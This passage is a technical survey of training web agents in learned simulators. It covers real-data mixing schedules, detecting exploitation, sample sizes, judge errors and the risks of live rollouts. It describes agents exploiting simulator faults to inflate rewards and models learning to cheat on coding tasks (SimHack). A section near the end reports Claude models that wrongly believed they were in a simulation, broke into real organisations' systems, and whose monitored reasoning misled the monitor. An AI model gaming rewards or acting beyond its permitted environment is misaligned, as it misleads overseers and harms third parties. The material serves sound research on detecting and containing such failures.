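These results support a rising share of real data, but the exact share seems to matter less. Starting at 50% instead of 5% made little difference to the final scores.

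Training the controller also took 100 or 200 MBPO runs per task, or between 2 million and 20 million real steps. That is 33 to 100 times as many as in the single run it was then used to improve, and the comparison with MBPO does not count these steps. Controllers trained on one robot transferred to similar robots with only a small loss. For a web agent, though, learning a schedule this way would use far more real rollouts than it could save.

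*M3* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by setting a schedule in advance for increasing the share of real data. Its agent designs analog circuits, with a standard circuit simulator as the real environment. The real share of each batch rises linearly from 5% to 95% over 15,000 steps, so the agent explores with plentiful but inaccurate data first and fine-tunes on accurate data later. The paper reports using much less real data than other methods. However, the amount of simulated data and the number of updates rise on the same schedule, and the agent uses a new network architecture, so the saving can't be attributed to the rising share alone.

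### What language-agent systems count

The table compares systems that train language-model agents. WMRL's agents write machine-learning code, and the others browse or search the web.

| System | Real data and its unit | Fixed or adaptive | Kind | Timing | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGym, simulation only | 0 new transitions | Fixed | Recordings, for the simulator only | Before agent training | Final real success |
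| DreamGym, two-stage | About 5,000 transitions | Fixed | New rollouts | After simulated training | Final real success |
| DynaWeb | 50% of trajectories | Fixed | Demonstrations | In every batch | Final real success, also at other shares |
| WebEvolver | Two rounds of attempts, no set share | Fixed | New rollouts | Before simulated practice | Final real success and page quality |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*, search agent | 0 new rollouts | Fixed | Recordings, for the simulator only | Before agent training | Final real score, against training on live search |
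| WMRL | About 10% of groups | Fixed share, adaptive weight | New executions | In every batch | Final real score and errors in simulated scores |

None of the web systems changes its real share in response to measured error. WMRL changes only the weight of its real groups.

What DynaWeb's 50% means depends on whether it counts rollouts or steps. If a batch has 50 demonstrations of ten steps each and 50 simulated attempts that stop after five, real data makes up half of the rollouts but two-thirds of the steps.

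| Unit | Real | Simulated | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Steps | 500 | 250 | 67% |
| Pages on which the agent acts | 550 | 200 | 73% |

The last row is higher because each simulated attempt begins on a real page. The most useful unit depends on the algorithm. DynaWeb's update averages over the tokens in each trajectory, so a long demonstration counts no more than a short attempt, and the share of trajectories is the better measure. An update that summed over tokens would give the demonstrations more influence.

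A share of zero can also be misleading, because it leaves out the recordings used to build the simulator, about 48,000 transitions for DreamGym on WebArena-Lite. Chen and colleagues trained six agents with that simulator, so the recordings come to about 8,000 transitions per agent. Adding the 5,000 from the real stage brings the total for each two-stage agent to about 13,000, or 16% of the real baseline's 80,000. A developer who trains only one such agent would need about 53,000, or two-thirds of the baseline.

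### A constant share

MBPO, DynaWeb and WMRL all mix a fixed share of real data into every update, though the share varies widely between them. This limits how far training can follow the simulator before real outcomes influence it.

In the checkout example, the share needed can be calculated. Suppose that skipping the phone field succeeds more often than filling it in by $a$ in the simulator and less often by $b$ in the real shop. If each group mixes both kinds of attempt and a fraction $s$ are new real rollouts with correct grades, training discourages skipping only when

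$$s > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

An agent that skips the field succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator and never in the real shop. The share of real data needed then depends on how often the agent succeeds when it fills in the field, assuming that rate is the same in both places.

| Success when filling in the field | Real share of attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 78% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |

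A 10% share of real data would be too small in every row, and on a hard task even 70% would not be enough. A constant share that works on one task can therefore fail on another, even with the same simulator error. WMRL corrects simulated scores, which helps by making $a$ smaller.

The formula does not apply to demonstrations because they never show the shortcut failing. DynaWeb's real data were demonstrations, so the 40% share at which its gains levelled off does not measure how well real data protects against exploitation.

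### A rising share

Increasing the share of real data during training addresses two problems that occur at different times. At first, the agent has so little real data that it may overfit, and simulated data helps. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained only on real data did worse on some complex tasks when it made 20 updates per real step instead of one. Later, real data is plentiful and the simulation model's errors become the main limit.

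The second half of this argument may carry over to web agents, but the first half can hurt their training. A web agent succeeds least often at the start of training, when, according to the table, the real share should be largest. A schedule that starts with a 5% real share would reinforce a shortcut that the agent found early. If the agent finds the shortcut later, the real share may have risen enough by then to prevent this.

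MBPO and group-relative training also differ in how much new real data a higher share requires. MBPO stores its real transitions and reuses them, so raising the share means drawing from the same store more often, and the agent takes no additional real steps. Group-relative training generally needs new attempts by the current agent for each update. With 100 updates of 64 attempts each, a constant 10% share requires 640 real attempts, while a rise from 5% to 95% requires about 3,200. A fair test for web agents would give both schedules the same number of real attempts.

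### Simulation first, real pages last

The most extreme rising schedule starts with only simulated rollouts, then switches to only real ones. It is meant for agents that rarely succeed on real pages, since simulated practice can improve them enough for real rewards to become informative. On WebShop, Chen and colleagues found that success rose much faster in the first 40 training steps with simulated rollouts than with real ones. Switching to real rollouts then helped on WebShop but not clearly on WebArena-Lite.

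The main danger is that the agent may have nearly lost the correct behaviour by the time it reaches real pages. Suppose that after simulated training it skips the phone field in 95% of attempts. It then succeeds in only 3% of real attempts, so 78% of groups of eight attempts contain no success to learn from. At the start of training, when it skipped the field in only 5% of attempts, about 99% of real groups would have contained both successes and failures, and the agent would have learned much more from the same number of real rollouts.

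WebEvolver reverses the order and ends with simulation, so no real stage corrects what the agent learns there. Neither system was tested with the opposite order, so their results do not show which order is better.

A developer using DreamGym's order also has to decide when to switch. Simulated success is a poor signal, because exploitation raises it too.

### Real data when the error grows

A developer could instead add real rollouts whenever the simulator's measured error rises. This would direct real data to where the simulator is failing, and would help with errors that become common only as the agent changes. Lai and colleagues cite an earlier robotics method by Gabriel Kalweit and Joschka Boedecker that set the real share according to uncertainty. Like AutoMBPO, that method tended to use more simulated data at first and more real data later.

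For language agents, the closest evidence is WMRL's weighting, which improved scores, though WMRL never collects more real outcomes when the error grows.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, adjust a different mixture during training. Their agents talk to a simulated user whose replies come either from fixed rules or from a language model. A coding agent reads the training logs at regular intervals and can change the proportion of each kind of reply, along with the rules, rewards and other settings. The system scored about 15% higher overall than the strongest alternative. This shows that changing a mixture during a run is practical, but the proportion is not a share of real data, because neither kind of reply comes from a real person.

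Whether such a trigger works can depend on what it measures. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 93% of attempts in a real text-based household game and 97% in a simulator made by prompting a language model. Replaying the simulated actions in the real game succeeded only 3% of the time. A trigger that compared the two success rates would have registered a difference of only four points. With a simulator that tracked the game's constraints, simulated success fell to 88%, but 85% of the replays succeeded.

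An average error rate can also hide where the errors are. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, a fine-tuned model predicted the next board in a seven-player strategy game without knowing the other players' moves. Its predictions were exactly right 40.0% of the time in phases where players interact little, and 1.8% of the time in phases where they interact a lot. On the web, auction bids and the availability of the last item in stock also depend on other people. A developer could measure errors separately for each kind of page and collect real rollouts mainly for the kinds with the most errors.

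A trigger based on the simulator's uncertainty would miss mistakes made with low uncertainty, like the checkout fault. Any trigger based on real rollouts needs some real rollouts from the beginning, because otherwise there is nothing to measure.

### Rollout length as a second control

Developers can also limit the simulator's influence by ending simulated rollouts sooner. Janner and colleagues derive a penalty for simulated branches of $k$ steps that start from stored real states. Combining two of their terms and leaving out a constant factor gives

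$$\frac{\gamma^k}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_\pi + \frac{k}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_m$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the real states, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error per step under the current policy. A longer branch reduces the penalty from policy shift because the agent follows its current policy for longer, but it adds more model error. Extending a branch from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the total penalty only if $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$.

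With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 16 steps for a model error of 0.02, 7 steps for 0.05, 3 steps for 0.08 and zero for 0.1 or more. A more cautious version of the bound, which uses only the model's error on old data, always gives zero.

Janner and colleagues lengthened the branches from 1 to 15 steps as the model improved for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Branches fixed at one step retained much of the benefit, 200-step branches did worse, and 500-step branches were too inaccurate for effective learning. But the right length varies between tasks. Lai and colleagues found that even two steps did harm for three other robots.

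One-step branches would work poorly for most web agents. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that branches can reduce error, but that very short ones can produce a policy that ignores future rewards. MBPO's critic avoids much of this problem by estimating the rewards that would come after the branch ends. Group-relative training has no such estimate, and the outcome reward comes only at the end of the task.

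If a task takes ten steps and branches start equally often from each of its ten pages, only 10% of one-step branches can reach the end. Half of five-step branches can, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that four or five steps worked best.

Rollout length can also vary within a training run. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO so that branches depend on where the model is uncertain. The survey by Li and colleagues describes another approach, which makes rollouts more stable by restricting the simulator's output, for example to valid web code.

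The real share of steps also depends on the length of the simulated attempts. In the DynaWeb example, extending them from five steps to ten would lower that share from 67% to 50%, although half the trajectories would still be real. A developer who tests different lengths should therefore report the real share of both steps and trajectories.

### What a developer can justify now

No study appears to have shown that a particular share of real data prevents a web agent from exploiting its simulator. The closest evidence comes from Janner and colleagues, who compared a trained Hopper policy's scores in the learned model and the real environment. The scores were highly correlated, which suggests little exploitation. They attribute this to short branched rollouts rather than the share of real data, and Hopper, a hopping-robot task, has little in common with web tasks.

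If a working sandbox is available, the easiest choice to defend is collecting new real rollouts steadily from early in training, while the agent still succeeds often enough to learn from them. WMRL's 10% share of real data is a reasonable starting point but not a safety threshold, and WMRL needed its score corrections to outperform real training. The developer should raise the share of real data if simulated successes increasingly fail when replayed on the real site. Simulated rollouts should start from real pages and be just long enough to finish a useful part of the task.

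A final stage on real pages is also worth trying, especially if the agent already succeeds fairly often, as it did on WebShop. Agents that almost never succeed should probably learn from demonstrations first. If the developer can't collect new real rollouts, mixing demonstrations into the batches can still improve the agent, but the developer would have no evidence that this limits exploitation.

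There is no good reason yet to prefer a rising share of real data for web agents. Testing one would require training several copies of the same agent, each with the same number of real rollouts but a different schedule, and regularly measuring their success in both simulated and real environments.

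## How many real rollouts does it take to detect exploitation?

The number depends on whether a developer looks for a drop in the success rate or for error messages that the simulator failed to predict. In the checkout example, real success falls from 57% to 30% by the time the agent skips the phone field in half its attempts. About 50 real rollouts before and 50 after would usually reveal that drop. When the agent skips the field in only 15% of attempts, real success is still 51%, and detecting the drop would take about 1,100 rollouts at each point. But 19 rollouts at the later point would have a 95% chance of including at least one unpredicted error message.

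Rollouts used this way are measurements. They stay out of training, unlike anchor groups, whose real scores correct the training rewards.

### Rising rewards, falling scores

The warning sign is that simulated success keeps rising while real success stalls or falls. *LOGIGEN* describes a similar pattern in agents that handle customer service requests. The agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, read and changed records in a working database, and its reward depended on the database's contents. The customer, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, was the only simulated part.

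The experiment compared two training runs that differed in the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The customer's phrasing was predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher training rewards and reached them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in tests, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high throughout with DeepSeek-V3.2, the customer used in training, so a developer who tested only with that model would have missed the drop. The scores of the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent's.

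A lower score with an unfamiliar customer isn't enough to show exploitation. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), one unchanged agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. *LOGIGEN* offers stronger evidence because the score with the same unfamiliar customer rose and then fell.

The remedy was to make the simulated customer less predictable. *LOGIGEN* treats raising the temperature as a first step and suggests using several models as customers, with varied personas and interruptions. *MIMESIS* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing, with nine user models that the agents did not encounter in training.

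All of these customers are simulated. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The *LOGIGEN* experiment therefore shows that its agent became too specialised to one simulated customer, but it doesn't show how much worse the agent would have served real ones.

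### A web agent measured in both places

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements for web agents. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for three rounds in the frozen WebWorld simulator, with a language model as the judge. They tested each version on 150 form-filling tasks, three times in the simulator and three times in a real browser. In the browser, the forms were working web pages, and a program checked the submitted values.

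| Version | Simulator, graded by the judge | Browser, graded by the judge | Browser, graded by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 31.1% | 25.6% |
| Round 1 | 78.0% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| Round 2 | 77.1% | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 49.8% | 44.4% |

A large gap between simulated and real success can exist before any training, so the sign of exploitation is a gap that grows during training. Here the gap narrowed from 49 points to 35, because simulated success rose by 4 points and real success by 19. Much of what the agent learned was to complete its tasks, and the share of real attempts that never submitted a form fell from 16.2% to 2.0%.

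The averages still hide a serious fault in one group of tasks, which required a choice that met several conditions at once. The judge passed 40% to 58% of attempts at these tasks in the simulator, depending on the version, but none of the 60 attempts by any version succeeded in the browser. Developers should therefore compare simulated and real success separately for each kind of task.

### Sample sizes

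If rollouts are independent, the number needed to estimate a success rate $p$ to within $\pm w$, with 95% confidence, is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

Estimating a success rate of 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes about 96 rollouts. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to about 384. One attempt at each of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks gives a margin of about 7.6 points.

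Comparing two checkpoints (saved versions of the agent) takes more rollouts, because both scores are uncertain. A developer needs about 390 rollouts of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in score from 55% to 45%, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

If a rare fault occurs in a fraction $f$ of rollouts, the chance that none of $n$ rollouts contains it is $(1-f)^n$. The table shows how many rollouts bring that chance down to 5%.

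| Share of rollouts with the fault | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 299 rollouts show no sign of the fault, the developer can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 1% of rollouts, but cannot rule it out. The developer also has to recognise the fault, because a single failed order looks like any other failure unless someone compares the error page with the simulator's prediction.

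### Repeated attempts and paired tasks

Repeated attempts at one task tell a developer less about other tasks than the same number of attempts at different ones, because some tasks are simply too hard for the agent and others are easy. With $m$ attempts per task, $n$ rollouts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. In the browser tests by Hashmi and colleagues, the final agent failed 67 of the 150 tasks all three times. With independent attempts and the same overall success rate, only about 26 tasks would have had three failures. Their counts imply a $\rho$ between 0.56 and 0.78, so the 450 attempts were worth roughly 175 to 210 independent ones. With a $\rho$ of 0.6 and eight attempts per task, matching 96 independent rollouts would take about 500.

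Even different tasks may not be independent, since 50 of the 150 were close variants of eight others. The attempts in each run also shared a random seed, and the same seed gave the lowest real score for all four versions of the agent. After the first round, the three seeds produced 60, 35 and 48 successes. This may be chance, but varying the seed within a run would be sensible.

A developer can use fewer rollouts by pairing them, which means testing both checkpoints on the same tasks and looking only at the tasks whose result changed. If success falls by 10 points because 20% of tasks change from success to failure and 10% change the other way, about 230 tasks are enough, instead of 390. It is realistic for 30% of tasks to change, since each round of training by Hashmi and colleagues improved simulated results on 23 to 28 of the 150 tasks and worsened them on 19 to 21.

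Pairing simulated attempts with real ones can also make an estimate of real success more precise. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a robotics method that combines many simulated attempts with a few such pairs. When simulated results predicted real ones poorly, the extra simulated attempts did not improve precision.

The same would nearly be true of the web agent. For the final version, the correlation between simulated and real results on the same task was about 0.38, so even unlimited simulation with control variates would save only about 14% of the real rollouts. Before training, the correlation was about 0.21 and the saving would have been 4%.

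### Testing every checkpoint

Exploitation can begin at any point in training, and earlier runs predict that point poorly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. A higher initial rate of cheating did not always make this step come earlier. They also ran eight training set-ups ten times each. When they used five runs of a set-up to predict the typical step in the other five, the prediction was off by about 24%. Developers therefore have to check regularly instead of once at the expected moment.

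Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints that have nothing wrong with them, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Reusing the same tasks changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the problem.

The standard correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, that increases the rollouts needed for each by about 90%. An alternative that uses fewer rollouts is to collect a second set only after an alarm, and to stop training only if both sets show a fall. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25% per checkpoint, or about 5% over 20 checkpoints. But a real fall also has to show up in both sets, so an 80% chance of detecting it becomes 64%. This matters less if the exploitation keeps growing, because it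 will be easier to detect at later checkpoints.

### What to compare besides success

Simulated and real success rates can be almost equal even if most of the simulated attempts would fail on the real site. A real rollout contains much more information than its final score, and a developer can use that information without running more rollouts.

The simulator can predict the result of every real action, which shows where its pages first differ from the site's. The comparison has to focus on what the action did. Xiao and colleagues found that measures of structural similarity give nearly every simulator a low score, because the code of web pages varies so much. They use two other measures:

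- The Factuality Score comes from a language model that judges whether the predicted page shows the action's correct effect.
- The Web Turing Score depends on whether a language model can tell the predicted page from the real one.

The Factuality Score is the right metric for detecting exploitation, because a false order confirmation could look entirely realistic and therefore do well on the Web Turing Score.

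Tasks that always succeed in the simulator and always fail on the real site are a good place to start reading rollouts. Hashmi and colleagues found 29 such tasks for their final agent. They also note that the simulator can display a value the agent never entered.

The judge also needs checking, because in the browser it passed 7.5% to 10.4% of the attempts that the program failed, though it never failed one that the program passed. During training, it had accepted forms with totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct answer was 21,042. For the final agent, the judge's false passes account for about 5 points of the 35-point gap. The other 30 points are the difference between the judge's pass rates on simulated and real attempts. Not all of that difference comes from errors in the simulated pages, because the browser also presented pages differently and rejected some malformed commands that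 the simulator had accepted.

A false pass can occur only when the agent fails. If an agent succeeds 45% of the time and the judge passes 10% of failures, 100 real rollouts will contain about five or six false passes. That is enough to show that false passes occur, but too few to tell whether they are becoming more common.

### Does the simulator rank agents correctly?

A simulator that is too optimistic about every agent could still help a developer choose between them. In the WebShop experiments by Li and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and real success across seven agents was about 0.97 with one simulator and 0.90 with another. But the agents' real success rates ranged from 6% to 61%, and agents that far apart are easy to rank. Even the simulator with the higher correlation misordered two pairs of agents whose real success rates were less than five percentage points apart.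 None of the seven agents had trained in the simulator.

Successive checkpoints of one agent are usually much closer together. For the four versions in the table above, the correlation was about 0.73. Round 1 scored slightly higher than round 2 in the simulator, although round 2 was 12 points better in the browser. The simulated difference was four attempts out of 450, so the reversal may be noise, but a developer who relied on the simulated scores would have kept the worse agent.

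Four checkpoints are also too few to establish that a simulator ranks them correctly. *CivWorldBench* (2026) points out that an exact two-sided test with four models cannot give a p-value below 0.083. Even a perfect ranking would therefore miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching that threshold takes at least five checkpoints, and with only five the ranking must be perfect.

The errors may also be largest for the best agents, which developers most need to tell apart. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two learned simulators on eight robot-control policies, with a conventional physics simulator as the reference. One learned simulator ranked all eight correctly. The other had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference, but it put several policies in the wrong order and underestimated the three strongest by 12 to 18 points.

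### Keeping the test independent

Validation rollouts become less reliable once a developer uses them to choose a checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and each gets its own 96 rollouts. The best of the 20 scores will average nearly 60% through luck alone. The developer can still use the scores to choose, but needs new rollouts to measure the chosen checkpoint's success rate.

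Using validation rollouts in training does more damage. If the simulator learns the missing error message from a validation attempt in one shop, its predictions for that shop will improve, but it may still predict a false confirmation in another shop that requires a postcode. The gap would then close in later tests on the first shop, while the agent kept exploiting the same kind of fault elsewhere.

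A developer can avoid both problems by dividing the tasks into three sets before training starts. The first supplies the training data, including any recordings used to fit the simulator. The second is for regular checks and for choosing a checkpoint, and the third is for a single test of the final agent. Close variants of a task should all go into the same set, so that neither the agent nor the simulator is trained on a variant of a test task. Keeping some websites out of the training set entirely would also show whether the results extend to new sites.

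The reserved set can be much smaller than the simulated test. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller selection of tasks that covers every type and includes both easy and hard ones. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. They should also use separate human conversations to improve the simulator and to evaluate it. For a web agent, developers should similarly use separate real rollouts to refit the simulator and to test it. If a developer retrains the agent to fix a problem found in the final test, that test set has become part of development, and the next final test needs new tasks.

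## What does a real check cost when the action has consequences?

A real rollout needs a browser, a server and a grader, and engineers have made the first two much cheaper. But it may also place an unwanted order or delete something that can't be restored, and faster servers don't reduce that risk. If the possible damage is large, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh the whole computing bill. Developers therefore tend to keep real rollouts away from irreversible steps, which leaves the simulator untested on those steps.

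### Servers, browsers and resets

Chen and colleagues could run only four browsing sessions at a time for their real WebArena baseline, even after what they call extensive engineering effort. If each of the baseline's 80,000 transitions took ten seconds, collecting them would take about 56 hours with four sessions and about 33 minutes with 400. They also reset the sites by hand, and only after the agent had attempted every training task once, so an order or forum post from an early task could remain during later ones.

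According to *AsyncWebRL* (2026), each training run for a web agent that reads screenshots takes hundreds of GPU-hours and hundreds of concurrent browser sessions. *WebGym* (2026) identifies slow rollout collection as the main bottleneck, and its system lets each attempt proceed without waiting for the others in its round. *AsyncWebRL* also keeps the browsers running between rounds, and reports training 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as with earlier open systems. *OpAgent* (2026) trains on WebArena's sites and live websites together, which shows that the same kind of browser cluster can serve both sandboxes and the open web.

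Parallel attempts must not affect one another. *AMBER* (2026) gives every attempt its own browser session, so that cookies don't carry over, and its own copy of the website. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, point out that separate copies duplicate a lot of software, since the attempts differ only in their data. Their system runs the software once and stores each attempt's changes separately. To reset an attempt, it discards those changes and returns to the original data.

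With eight environments running at once, this design achieved up to 6.2 times the throughput of ordinary containers. It used about a ninth of the memory per environment and a five-hundredth of the additional storage. Sharing did no measurable harm to training, as a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 13.05% on WebArena after training in the shared system and 12.93% after training in ordinary containers.

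The system can also copy an attempt's state partway through a task. A developer could then start a real attempt from the same point as a simulated one, which would make it easier to test methods like DynaWeb that begin many simulated attempts mid-task.

### Sites that limit or refuse automated visitors

The owner of a live website can limit how fast a developer collects data. If a shop accepts one request every five seconds from each developer, a batch of 64 ten-step attempts takes at least 53 minutes, however many browsers the developer runs.

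Such limits are common. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) reports that, of 94 websites, 24 limited the rate of requests and 9 used a protective firewall, and it notes that the sample may favour permissive sites. In *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026), 5 of 30 popular sites blocked an automated visit: two social media sites, a marketplace, a review site and a real-estate site. The sample is small, but people trade and post in public on these sites, so real rollouts may be hardest to collect where actions affect other people.

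Blocked attempts also waste money. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases and applying for jobs, across 144 live websites. Some agents repeatedly retried pages that were blocking them as bots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser calls in successful attempts and 120 in failed ones. An agent early in training, which fails often, may therefore cost more per attempt than a good one unless the developer limits the number of steps.

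### The price of an attempt and its grade

In the same tests, the average API cost per task ranged from $0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $7.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, 100 validation rollouts would cost between $11 and $751. A developer who trains an open model pays for GPU time instead.

Grading adds human labour because a person first had to complete and record the workflow for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded each attempt by comparing it with the recording. The same recording was used for all eight models, so the human labour grows with the number of tasks, not attempts.

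Zhang and colleagues report that this judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet's own attempts and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. However, the judge did not correctly identify any of GPT-5.4's successes. It passed 10 of the 153 attempts, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they passed no attempt in common. A judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with the reviewers 91.5% of the time.

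Unless one of the published figures is wrong, an agreement rate is a poor measure of a judge when the agent rarely succeeds. People should check every attempt the judge passes, which takes little work when there are only ten, and a sample of those it fails.

### Which actions can an agent undo?

Searching and reading change nothing that matters to the site or its users. For other actions, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a complete undo. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The table applies these conditions to some common actions.

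| Action | What undoing it requires | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for sneakers | Nothing | Read-only |
| Adding a pair to the cart | Removing it | Reversible |
| Deleting a saved address | A copy of the address | Reversible with a copy, otherwise irreversible |
| Placing an order | The shop's cooperation | Irreversible, though a refund limits the loss |
| Sending a message | Impossible after delivery | Irreversible |

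Deleting a message afterwards does not help, because the recipient may already have read it.

Researchers classify actions differently. *WebOperator* (2025), a method that lets web agents explore several possible actions, treats any change to stored data as destructive, including form submissions and changes to cookies. *WebGuard* (2025) classifies actions by their consequences and puts adding an item to a cart in its lowest risk level. Consequences matter more for estimating costs, since a rule based on stored data puts adding an item to a cart in the same class as a bank transfer. But software can detect a change to stored data more easily than it can judge how serious the change is.

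Careful classification still leaves many doubtful cases. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 software tools that agents can use, and one of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original and 67 were more severe. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might notice a change and who could reverse it. Their system treats unrecognised actions as irreversible, which is a sensible default for training too.

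Undoing an action can also cause damage. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes someone else had made in the meantime. A developer who resets a test account while other rollouts are using it could erase the changes made by those rollouts in the same way.

### Five ways to limit the harm

Developers can make real checks safer in several ways, but each leaves something untested.

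| Method | What it tests | What it fails to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Live pages without login | Search, navigation and public content | Account pages and the results of submissions |
| Test account on a live site | Pages behind the login and changes to the account | Behaviour that depends on a real customer's history or money |
| Resettable sandbox | The whole task, including the final step | Differences between the copy and the live site |
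| Stopping before the final submission | The pages before it and the content of the submission | The site's response |
| Human approval | Approved actions on the live site | What would have followed a refused action |

A test account protects the user but not third parties. A message sent from it still reaches a real person, and an order still removes a pair of sneakers from the shop's stock. The shop could provide a test mode that accepts orders without fulfilling them, but an outside developer usually can't.

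A sandbox avoids this harm and still lets the agent finish the task. In the checkout example, a copy of the shop that requires a phone number would return the error message missing from the simulator's training data. But the copy has no real bank that might decline a card, and no other customers who might buy the last pair.

ClawBench runs agents on live sites and stops each attempt just before the action would take effect. While recording each task, a person identifies the network request that would commit the action, such as the one that submits an order. During the agent's attempt, a program watches the browser's traffic, saves that request and blocks it before it reaches the website. In the human recordings, the program blocked the right request every time and never interfered with ordinary navigation.

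Zhang and colleagues say this protection covers only the request that the person marked. An agent exploring during training might take some other irreversible action before reaching that request. The researchers also exclude tasks with several irreversible steps, account changes they could not control, and payments with no safe point to stop. The method therefore often can't cover the tasks that most need a safe test.

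Blocking the request also prevents developers from seeing how the website would respond. If the agent leaves the phone field empty, the saved request has no phone number, so a judge that compares it with the person's recording can correctly fail the attempt. The judge's verdict corrects the agent's reward, but developers still don't have the error page they need to correct the simulator.

Human approval allows the final action to go ahead, but it takes someone's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs of tool-using agents that were not under attack. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. If web agents needed approval equally often and each decision took 30 seconds, a person would spend about 80 minutes on approvals for 100 validation rollouts, and about 570 hours for a training run with 43,200 attempts, like OpenWebRL's.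 Approval is therefore practical for validation but not for most training.

Approval also affects which data the developer collects. A careful reviewer who notices the empty phone field will refuse the order, so the error page never appears. If approvals take hours, the agent may have changed a lot by the time an outcome arrives. Sherry Yang warns that such delays make training unstable, especially for rare, high-cost actions, which may have large advantages. For example, if one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it has an advantage of +2.65.

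### Agents that assume nothing is real

All of these methods depend on the developer knowing which actions can reach the outside world. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, from security tests rather than web-agent training, in which that assumption was wrong. Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

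The model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that its environment was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence, the model stopped only once that evidence was unambiguous. Monitoring its written reasoning would not have helped, because that reasoning led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion.

Developers of web agents should enforce isolation in the network, for example by blocking every address outside the sandbox, and test that the block works. Telling the agent that it is in a sandbox does not stop it from acting on real sites. An agent trained mostly in a simulator has also had little reason to learn caution, since a mistaken order there has no real consequences, and it may not become careful when the pages are real.

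### The steps that nobody runs

If real rollouts always stop before irreversible actions, developers test the simulator least where its errors matter most. Suppose a purchase takes ten steps. The first nine are safe to run on the live site, and the simulator gets 2% of them wrong. Developers never run the tenth step live, and the simulator gets it wrong 40% of the time. The real checks will show 98% accuracy, even though 40% of the simulated purchases that reach the last step end with the wrong result.

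Refitting the simulator on these rollouts would improve its predictions for the first nine steps but not the tenth. It would also remove the shortcuts that depend on errors in the early steps, leaving only those that work at the end. Partial checks could therefore shift exploitation towards irreversible actions instead of preventing it. This is a prediction based on how training works, and no web-agent experiment appears to have tested it.

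WebWorld shows how the gap arises, because its exploring agents were banned from making payments. In the data that Xiao and colleagues collected, clicks make up 77% of the recorded actions and filling in text fields only 5%. They built their test set with the same collection process, so it probably has the same gap. Their largest simulator's average score of 71% for predicting the effects of actions is therefore little evidence of how well it predicts the effects of payments. The models in EnvSimBench were also worse at predicting the results of actions that change something, so the missing data concerns a kind of action that simulators already predict less well.

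Developers can collect some of the missing data without running an agent on a live shop. They can run the irreversible steps in sandboxes built on similar shop software and train the simulator on the results. A site's owner may have an even better source in its own records. Real customers leave fields empty and have cards declined, so the server has already returned the error pages the simulator needs to learn. Using those records would require removing personal information.

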